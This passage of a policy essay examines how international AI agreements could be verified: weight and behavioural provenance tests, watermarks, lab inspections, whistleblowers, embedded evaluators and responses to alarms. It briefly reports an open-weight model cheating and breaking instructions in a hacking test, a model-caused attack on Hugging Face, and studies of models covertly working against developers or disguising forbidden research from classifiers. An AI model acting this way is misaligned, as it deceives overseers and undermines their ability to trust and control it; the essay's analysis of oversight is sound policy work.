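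The score may also be misleading. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 violated instructions when Irregular tested its hacking skills. The Japanese institute also warns that a model may have seen published attacks on ExploitBench's flaws during training. Memorised answers can still help an attacker, but they are poor evidence of how much computing the developer used. To estimate that, the verifier needs new, secret problems.

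Capability tests are particularly weak at revealing distillation. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts were sceptical. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought distillation had clearly contributed but explained nowhere near all of the model's performance, and attributed many of the gains to its size. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. A verifier using that trend as the baseline would have seen nothing unusual even if the White House was right, because the trend already includes whatever Chinese developers have gained from American models.

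Poor results in some subjects are also not a clear sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in mathematics and hacking could indicate distillation, but Moonshot could equally have chosen to focus on other subjects.

A verifier also can't rule out copying just because a model outperforms the supposed original. GLM 5.1 was allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, yet it beat Opus on many public benchmarks and in a private hacking test described in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*.

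### Comparing weights

If the verifier can obtain both models' weights, it can compare them directly. Fine-tuning an existing model usually changes each weight only slightly, while models trained separately from different random starting weights end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they behave alike.

Cosine similarity, a standard measure, is 1 for two lists of numbers that match up to a constant factor and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One layer of a large model might contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 17 million in all. Two random tables of that size would typically have a similarity of around 1/4,096, or 0.0002, while a lightly fine-tuned copy would score close to 1. Real models have some structure in common, so the verifier would first measure the similarity between models known to be unrelated. A score near 1 across many layers would then be about the strongest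 evidence a technical test can give that one model came from the other, or both from a common ancestor. The score would not establish which was the original or whether the copying was allowed.

Z.ai's statement about GLM-5.3 is easy to check this way because the weights of both GLM models are public. Suspected theft is harder to check, since the victim's weights are secret and the suspect's may be too. Both companies would have to bring their weights to a secure place that neither controls. A low score would not fully clear the suspect, because some ways of reorganising a model change the stored numbers without changing its behaviour. The comparison also can't detect distillation, because the student model keeps its own weights.

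### Comparing behaviour

Provenance testing looks for evidence that one model derives from another, and it can work without access to the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, found that a derived model's outputs stay statistically similar to its parent's. Their test compares the suspect model with a possible parent, and uses unrelated models to estimate how much similarity would arise without any derivation.

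Suppose a verifier gives 1,000 unfinished sentences to a suspect model and several older models, and records the next word each produces. The unrelated models produce the same word as the suspect 30% of the time, and the possible parent does so 40% of the time. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

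Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the models it identified as derived really were, and it found 80–90% of all the derived models. These are good results for a test that needs only ordinary paid access. But the largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 700 times as many. The study also focused on fine-tuning and similar changes, in which the new model starts from its parent's weights. A student distilled into a different base model may resemble its teacher much less, so the error rates may not apply to it.

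The test would be less reliable as a general search than these figures suggest. If half the pairs in such an experiment were derived, the midpoints of the ranges would imply that the test wrongly flags about 7% of unrelated pairs. If a verifier checked 1,000 new models and only 20 derived from a forbidden one, it would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag about 68. The verifier would do better to use the test on models that other evidence already makes suspicious. A positive result would then justify demanding the developer's training data, but not a penalty.

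A model can have more than one ancestor, because developers can distil from models that were themselves distilled. It might therefore resemble Claude even if its developer never queried Claude. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by producing a set of likely sources rather than just one. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and the method is designed to include every true source in the set at least that often while leaving out unrelated models. It can't show whether the developer used a source directly or through an intermediary, and it can't identify a source that the verifier has no access to.

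### Watermarks and borrowed names

A provider can prepare for later tests by putting a watermark in its model's answers. One kind uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal groups at every step, and makes the model choose slightly more often from the first. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how often the model chose from the first group. A student model trained on enough of these answers may learn a weaker form of this preference.

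The verifier then needs a large sample of the student's text. If the student chooses from the first group 51% of the time instead of 50%, about 62,500 tokens are enough to put the result five standard errors above chance. If the preference has faded to 50.1%, the verifier needs 6.25 million tokens, which a government can still afford. The key must stay secret until the test, because a distiller who had it could remove the marked preference from the data.

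A strong result would show that watermarked text had probably entered the student's training data. But the web contains huge amounts of AI-written text, so a developer who collected web pages in good faith would collect some of it too. To distinguish this from a deliberate campaign, the provider could use a different key for each customer. A verifier could then use the student's text to identify the account that had received the answers and look for it in the provider's logs, though the account might belong to someone who had only sold the transcripts.

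Some models identify themselves as another company's model when asked who made them. This is the weakest evidence of distillation, because the web is full of conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and a model trained on them may repeat the name. A distiller can also delete such sentences from its data, so a model that gives its own name may still have been distilled from another. At most, a wrong name is a reason to run more reliable tests.

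According to Nvidia's description, K3's developer has not disclosed its training data or how it collected them. Outsiders can measure how K3 behaves, but they can't determine how much of its ability came from Fable without that information.

### Models that nobody can examine

All these tests require the model's weights or at least some of its answers. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to provide either, and a government that steals a model can run it in a secure building for years.

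A verifier may detect a hidden model indirectly if its holder uses it to train a public one. If the hidden model is a stolen copy, the company it came from can provide the original for comparison, and a behavioural test may reveal the connection. If the holder trained the hidden model from scratch, the verifier has no original to compare with and would see only a public model that is better than its developer's records can explain. If the holder never uses the hidden model to train a public one, there is even less to find, mainly the chips that run it and the people who know about it.

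## Inspecting laboratories and their staff

A finished model can go unnoticed on a few chips, but building one takes months of work by people who write code, book computing time and discuss results. A verifier who can read their records or talk to them may learn of a forbidden model while it is still being planned.

### Finding a project before it produces a model

In the time-margin formula, detection time (D) counts from the day the forbidden model first works. If inspectors find the project three months before that day, D is minus three months. With the four-month lag at the low end of AISI's range for hacking, and one month for governments to respond,

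time margin = 4 − (−3) − 1 = 6 months

A government that acts within that month also stops the project two months before there is anything to steal or distil, which is more warning than a test of a finished model can give.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about accidents. Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its public release. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

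Inspectors who look for plans will sometimes investigate work that would have stayed within the rules, because early evidence is ambiguous. Half-written training code, for example, may belong to a run that nobody ever starts.

### What inspectors could see and check

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code repositories and records of what the chips are doing. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security does. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and computing jobs.

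With these records, inspectors could check for violations that power meters can't detect, including breaches of Choussat and Khoja's proposed limits on post-training and automated research. They could also confirm that a data centre equipped only for inference has stayed that way, and that emergency shutdown switches work.

Choussat and Khoja think a government could set up inspections quickly at home after a political shock, but they give no timetable. As a rough guide, Anthropic took about a month to go from promising outside evaluators in September 2026 to announcing that the first team had access, and OpenAI took about two months to sign its first agreements. Foreign inspectors would need longer, because two governments would have to negotiate what the inspectors may see.

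Understanding the records is harder than obtaining them. Three outside researchers examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Choussat and Khoja also suggest using AI agents to search company data, so their inspectors would face the same problem, but they would have far more than six days to check the results.

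### Methods for checking a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 methods governments could use to verify a ban on research that advances frontier AI. It covers secret state projects and academics or small groups who defy the ban, as well as established companies. The table gives ten of the methods.

| Method | Existing example | Scher's assessment |
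|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects | One of the best ways to find secret projects; easy to start |
| Intelligence gathering | Searches for secret weapons programmes | Equally valuable, though AI research is harder to find because it needs few chips |
| Interviews | Chemical weapons inspectors may question staff at a site | Easy to start; the researcher's own country might oversee them |
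| International search warrants | Chemical weapons inspectors may demand short-notice visits, but never have | Useful because researchers leave paper trails |
| Lie detectors | The CIA and NSA test all staff | Unproven, and at most a reason to look further |
| AI review of all code | Programs that search code for bugs | Among the best methods for known companies, but inspectors must be sure that it covers everything |
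| Resident auditors | Every US nuclear power plant has had them since 1978 | Second on his list for known companies |
| Registered research plans | Clinical trials | Mainly prevents accidental violations |
| Records on request | Chemical weapons declarations | Easier to accept than auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Statements signed by several employees | US executives certify company accounts | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent cheat |

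Scher also considers tracking researchers. He estimates that tens of thousands of people could be relevant to frontier development, few enough for a verifier to notice when several change jobs at once. Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Known companies could install monitoring software on work devices and, if that wasn't enough, make staff work in secure rooms without personal phones.

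He is unsure how well all this would work. He worries most about a secret data centre, where none of the methods for known companies apply. He relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence to guard against that.

### Whether staff would speak up

Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a secret project has a 5% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 100 people then has a 99% chance of exposure within a year, and one with five people has a 23% chance. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.5%, the large project's chance of exposure falls to 39%.

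A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily such fear can arise. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took part in that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reports that, by Korbak's account, OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and denies punishing them for raising concerns.

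Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either account is a problem for a verifier. If the researchers are right, staff can lose their jobs for talking to inspectors. If OpenAI is right, even someone whose job was to talk to outside investigators went beyond helping them and revealed secrets. An agreement would need to state exactly what staff may tell inspectors.

The companies' own policies offer whistleblowers some protection. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation, provides an anonymous reporting line, and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI, which urges AI companies to publish such policies, called it the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier company in an undated report. AIWI found no published policy at xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The agencies OpenAI names are all American. An employee who reported a violation to a treaty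 body with Chinese members might need legal protection that no company can give. Scher suggests that governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are the closest existing equivalent to resident inspectors. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.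 According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

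OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

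OpenAI's chief executive had promised to match the access Anthropic gives assessors, and critics say the company has not done so. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

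One of the rules he quotes would make interviews much less useful for verifying a treaty. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but a verifier needs interviews precisely to learn what a company would rather not confirm.

### What inside access has revealed

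METR has already shown how much an outsider can learn from a company's private data. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, in a study that began before the September promises. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

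Unreleased models were important to this result. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

The study also shows how imprecise such a measurement can be. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, eleven weeks of privileged access would not have settled whether Anthropic was complying. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Interviews are better suited to finding out whether a project exists than to measuring its speed.

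METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold with the models it had on 15 July. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If models are copied after a four-month lag, that lag would have nearly run out by then. A treaty would need inspectors to report suspicions to governments long before finishing a study.

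### Invited evaluators and foreign inspectors

A company chooses its evaluators, negotiates the topics they cover and can decline to renew the arrangement, though it usually wants to know about the dangers they look for. A rival government's inspector would look for violations that the company or its government might be hiding. The agreement would have to set out the inspector's rights in advance, because a company or government that was hiding violations would otherwise restrict those rights.

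METR's work shows that a company can open its systems to outsiders without halting its operations. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors could catch a company trying to deceive them. Beijing also wouldn't accept METR's reports as verification of American companies, because it would have to trust an American nonprofit that may not publish all its evidence.

### When inspection spreads secrets

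The central difficulty with inspection is that evidence of what makes one company fast is bound to help others become faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing it would risk handing out a "roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the material commercially sensitive, so Anthropic had a business reason for withholding it too.

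If foreign inspectors took information from the laboratories home, the diffusion lag (L) would shrink along with the detection time. In this invented example, governments need one month to respond (R).

| Arrangement | L | D | R | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits every three months, no leaks | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Resident inspectors, no leaks | 7 months | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months |
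| Resident inspectors, leaks cut the lag by two months | 5 months | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
| Resident inspectors, leaks cut the lag by four months | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |

Inspection improves the margin only if it shortens detection time by more than it shortens the lag. A rival that learns a method from an inspection must still do the training run, which limits how much the lag shrinks. During a pause, a stolen method is also of little use while inspectors are watching the rival's own laboratories, but it becomes valuable if the agreement collapses.

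Arms-control inspectors limit such losses through managed access, in which the host admits them but conceals details they don't need. Anthropic similarly keeps model architecture from METR. That exclusion would be a poor precedent for a ban on new AI methods, because a new method may well appear in the architecture. Scher suggests having software analyze the code and output only a conclusion, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would never see the code, but they would need proof that the software had analyzed all of it and that nobody had manipulated the result.

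Inspectors can also do all their analysis on the company's premises and take no files away. This protects weights and datasets well but ideas poorly. Scher notes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge. An inspector could remember it. Inspectors from neutral countries would have less reason to pass it on, and a waiting period before they could join a competitor would also reduce the risk of a leak. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include such a period. But people who can recognise a forbidden experiment are rare, and many of them already work for the companies under inspection.

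Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway. This is more convincing for China's government than for the many smaller developers who have no spies. The difference supports letting inspectors report confidentially to the two governments and keeping technical details out of anything the inspectors publish.

### Small groups working from public weights

Resident inspectors can be stationed only where there is a laboratory. Six inspectors at each of ten companies would be 60 people, but six at each of 500 small groups would be 3,000, and the verifier would first have to find the groups.

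Much useful research is small enough to stay hidden. Scher cites Barnett's study of the new methods in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the clusters that MIRI's draft treaty would register, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

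Small groups would still struggle to reach the frontier this way, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run on monitored chips and reject any run that used an unfamiliar method. A secret group could then use its discoveries only on its own hardware. Scher expects criminal penalties to cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

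These measures do little against a group that downloads a public model and improves it with published techniques. Such a group needs no new discovery and perhaps only a handful of people, so there is little for a code review or a whistleblower to reveal.

### When AI does the research

Automation could let well-equipped laboratories run secret projects with few people. Scher writes that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a secret project needs only chips. The verifier would then lose most of its potential whistleblowers and interviewees.

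Infobae reported that, as of October 2026, Anthropic staff had told METR that research there was advancing mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Verification methods that rely on people are therefore probably more useful now than they will be in a few years.

Automation could help inspectors at known companies, because an AI agent's work can leave a complete written record and monitoring software raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Classifiers could search everything a company's models read and write for signs of forbidden research, although users or the models might disguise it. This method would not cover secret data centres, where nobody would be running the classifiers.

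Scher also suggests preventing such systems from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Such a rule could not affect models whose weights are already public.

### Monitoring researchers

Many of these methods would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could misuse them to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or expand surveillance. The number of people affected depends on who counts as a relevant researcher. His estimates range from thousands, if only technical staff at frontier companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does.

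AI companies already record their employees' screens, and Choussat and Khoja could cite this in reply. But those employees accepted monitoring by their employer, and a foreign government could use the same records to find people to bribe or threaten. Chinese citizens at American companies would be especially at risk, since Choussat and Khoja name them as targets for coercion.

Reviewing research before publication would also affect universities, where scientists rely on open publication to find mistakes in each other's work. Lie detectors would harm innocent people directly. If a test wrongly flagged one honest person in ten, screening 10,000 honest researchers would put 1,000 of them under suspicion.

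The least intrusive methods are among the most useful. Scher considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and ranks it first among the ways to find secret projects, with lie detection near the bottom. For known companies, he ranks automated code review first and sealed workplaces last. Negotiators could therefore leave out lie detectors and sealed workplaces without losing much, limit monitoring to work devices at declared companies, and require an independent judge to approve any home search.

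## Judging an alarm and responding in time

No single monitoring method is reliable enough to prove a violation, so a verifier has to combine several. It must also decide how sure to be before acting. That decision is harder when models are copied within months, because every further check uses up some of that time.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, once fully built, verify an agreement without the other five.

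| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Current features have flaws, and fixing them could mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work explains all the computing, and trusted chips re-run samples | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
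| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer has to confirm that declared computing work happened as described, confirm that the rules allow it, find undeclared work in known data centres, and find hidden data centres. A careful cheat will exploit whichever of these four jobs the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in each of the first three categories but only 40% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching that cheat is about 40%. Better power meters in known data centres would not raise it.

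Several layers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time if their failures are independent, but 50% of the time if they always fail together because the same tricks defeat them all.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent and add that the layers based on people also protect the technical ones. A government that wanted to tamper with chips would need engineers to find a weakness or change a design, and any of them might talk. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told them that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design.

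The layers are not fully independent, though. Network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record, so a flaw in those computers could disable two layers at once. Fear of punishment could keep both whistleblowers and interviewees from speaking.

The six layers also cover only large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those using thousands of high-end chips for several months. A small distillation run falls outside that definition. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might also reveal small-scale use of a frontier model, but the other layers probably would not.

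### When the layers could be ready

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they give no date for that progress. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for FlexHEG, a proposed monitoring processor that would sit beside the AI chip.

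In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies, they answer "no" today and "maybe" after five years. These rough estimates already assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss and that training methods improve quickly.

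An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on people and intelligence agencies in its first years, and many early alarms would be ambiguous.

### How often an alarm is right

In an invented example, inspectors monitor 10,000 sites, and 100 of them (1%) are violating the agreement. A test flags 90% of the violating sites but also 5% of the compliant ones. It therefore flags 90 violating sites and 495 compliant ones, so a flagged site has only about a 15% chance (90 ÷ 585) of being in violation.

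The inspectors then give the flagged sites a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, 81 guilty sites and about 25 innocent ones will test positive again, so a site that tests positive twice has about a 77% chance of being guilty.

Suppose the first alarm comes on the day the forbidden model first works, each further test takes two months, governments need one month to respond, and the diffusion lag is four months.

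| Positive tests | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of guilt | Lag remaining | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% | 4 months | 3 months |
| Two | 81 | 25 | 77% | 2 months | 1 month |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98% | None | −1 month |

Waiting for the second result uses half the lag, and waiting until the verifier is nearly certain uses all of it. Each extra test also clears some violators by mistake, so a verifier who required three positive results would miss 27 of the 100 violators.

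A second test that measures much the same thing as the first adds far less evidence than an independent test would. If unusual software at an innocent site sets off one power meter, it will probably set off another. If half of the 495 innocent sites failed the second test for the same reason as the first, the chance of guilt after two positive results would be about 25% instead of 77%.

If only one site in 1,000 were breaking the agreement, a site with two independent positive tests would have about a 25% chance of being guilty. But if a credible informant had already led inspectors to put the chance at 30% for one site, a single positive test would raise it to 89%. Tips from staff and intelligence agencies are therefore a good way to choose which sites to test first.

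Inspectors could avoid the two-month wait by giving every site both tests from the start, but they would then have to run the second test 10,000 times instead of 585. Baker and colleagues estimate that most methods can be made several times faster for roughly that many times the cost, but saving hours is of little use if diplomats then need days to decide.

How much certainty a response needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. After one positive test, there are 5.5 innocent sites for every guilty one, so a measure applied to all of them is worthwhile only if stopping one violation prevents more than 5.5 times the harm that one mistake does. After two positive tests, the same measure would be worthwhile even if a mistake did three times as much harm as a violation. This favours mild, reversible measures at first and heavier ones later.

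### What to do on weak evidence

The simplest response is to ask for an explanation. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the draft treaty's governing council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must then admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours. If the council decided quickly, the whole process would take about a week, a small part of even a four-month lag.

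But the council can call such an inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country unless the council changes the number, which is too few to check hundreds of doubtful alarms. Negotiators could let an inspection go ahead unless both governments opposed it. They could also treat a refusal as evidence of guilt, which Baker and colleagues note is already the presumption in nuclear non-proliferation.

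If an explanation isn't enough, Baker and colleagues suggest investigating the suspicious site more closely, then using more intrusive methods, such as letting inspectors read code they normally couldn't see. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

Freezing a single training run does less damage than switching off a data centre. The developer saves the partly trained model, stops, and can resume from the same point if inspectors clear the run. If the forbidden model isn't finished, the freeze also keeps the diffusion lag from starting. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle for two months would cost about $29 million at $2 per chip-hour, or less if the chips could do other permitted work.

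The equivalent measure for a model that already works is to suspend outside access. This stops new distillation but not theft, so the company would also have to limit which employees can access the weights. A suspension costs little if the model isn't yet on sale. If businesses already rely on it, the company could begin by closing it to new customers and capping each existing customer's use.

If the chance of guilt is 15%, most companies affected by these measures would be innocent. A freeze should therefore apply only to the suspicious run and end automatically when the second test is due, unless that test is positive. A negative second result would reduce the chance of guilt to about 2%, low enough to let the run continue. Companies that inspectors clear should receive compensation.

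Without limits on freezes, a government could use accusations to slow its rivals. If a company leads by seven months and its competitors keep working, four two-month freezes in a row would wipe out its lead. Someone other than the accuser should therefore decide whether to impose a freeze, and should require new evidence before repeating one.

Holding measures are much less effective at hidden sites, because their owners won't admit there is anything to freeze. Once the council has called an inspection, the draft treaty lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The officials might stop someone from removing a rack of chips, but someone could still send the weights out over a network.

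### What to do on strong evidence

Heavier measures do damage that is hard to reverse. If the draft treaty's council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. Baker and colleagues also list export controls, withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. The other parties could also stop complying, but that would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

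In the example, almost a quarter of the sites with two positive tests are innocent. Two positive tests are therefore a reasonable basis for extending a freeze and sending in more inspectors, but a poor one for confiscating chips. Before confiscating chips, governments should have a different kind of evidence, such as training logs that match a witness's account. They can save time by agreeing in advance on the penalty for each finding, and by preparing the penalty while the last test is under way.

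They also have to decide whom to penalise. A company may have acted without its government's knowledge, or a customer may have misled the data centre it rented from. Baker and colleagues propose requiring data-centre owners and host governments to report violations on their premises or territory. If a government reported a company promptly, that would suggest the company had acted alone. Failure to report would suggest that the government was involved, although it might have missed the violation.

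A cheater might also commit many small violations, each too doubtful to justify a full penalty. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing partial penalties, or full penalties only some of the time.

Beyond sanctions, the draft treaty allows a member to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb a data centre if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat these "protective actions" as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

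These safeguards would be weakest when models spread quickly. The draft lets members skip the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and with a four-month lag, a government could describe almost any violation that way. The review comes too late to prevent a mistaken attack, and a nuclear-armed country might retaliate regardless of what it had promised. Scher and colleagues include these powers because they believe a clear threat will deter violations. But threatening to bomb data centres based on uncertain tests could also start the kind of conflict an agreement should help avoid.

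Chips that shut down unless they regularly receive a new digital licence would make force less necessary and could cut the response time to almost nothing. But whoever controlled the licences could cripple another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. The accused country could then veto a shutdown if it were one of those parties, and would otherwise have to trust its rivals with the power to shut down its chips.

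### When a model has already spread

Once others have the forbidden model, punishing its developer may deter future violations but can't contain the model. The verifier should add it to the list of models in circulation and test it like any published model.

The thresholds then need revising, especially the limit on post-training. That limit has to fall or cover more kinds of work because people can now build on the forbidden model. The draft treaty's emergency procedure for changing thresholds suits this better than its review conferences, which meet only every three years, about six times the typical diffusion lag.

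Governments will also face pressure to loosen the limits, because developers who obeyed the rules can't build a model that others already have. But if the limits rose after every leak, a government could get around them by leaking a model on purpose. A better compromise would let members run the leaked model for defensive work but forbid them to train other models at that level.

Restricting large-scale serving, which means running many copies of a model at once, can limit the damage. A model of Kimi K3's size needs at least eight advanced chips, so a data centre with 10,000 chips could run up to 1,250 copies. Inspectors could keep the model out of large declared data centres even though they couldn't find every eight-chip machine. This would hinder anyone who wanted to run thousands of attacks or automated research projects at once, but not someone who needed only one copy. It would also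 require closer monitoring of inference, which Scher and colleagues consider more invasive than monitoring training. This is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model.

Baker and colleagues doubt that limits can hold back a capability indefinitely, because chips become more plentiful and training methods more efficient. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. If a model is good at hacking, for example, defenders could use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software before others have the same ability. If defenders needed longer, governments could restrict chip production, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

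Defence will work better against some dangers than others. Scher and colleagues suggest that attacking may stay much cheaper than defending in the case of biological weapons. Governments should therefore act on weaker evidence when an alarm concerns such a capability than when defenders can repair most of the damage.

### Leaving the agreement

A country that no longer wants to obey the limits can also leave the agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute might end. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed set conditions for ending the whole agreement, and most deal only with how a single country can leave.

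Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

| Agreement | Notice required |
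|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months |
| New START (2010) | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months |

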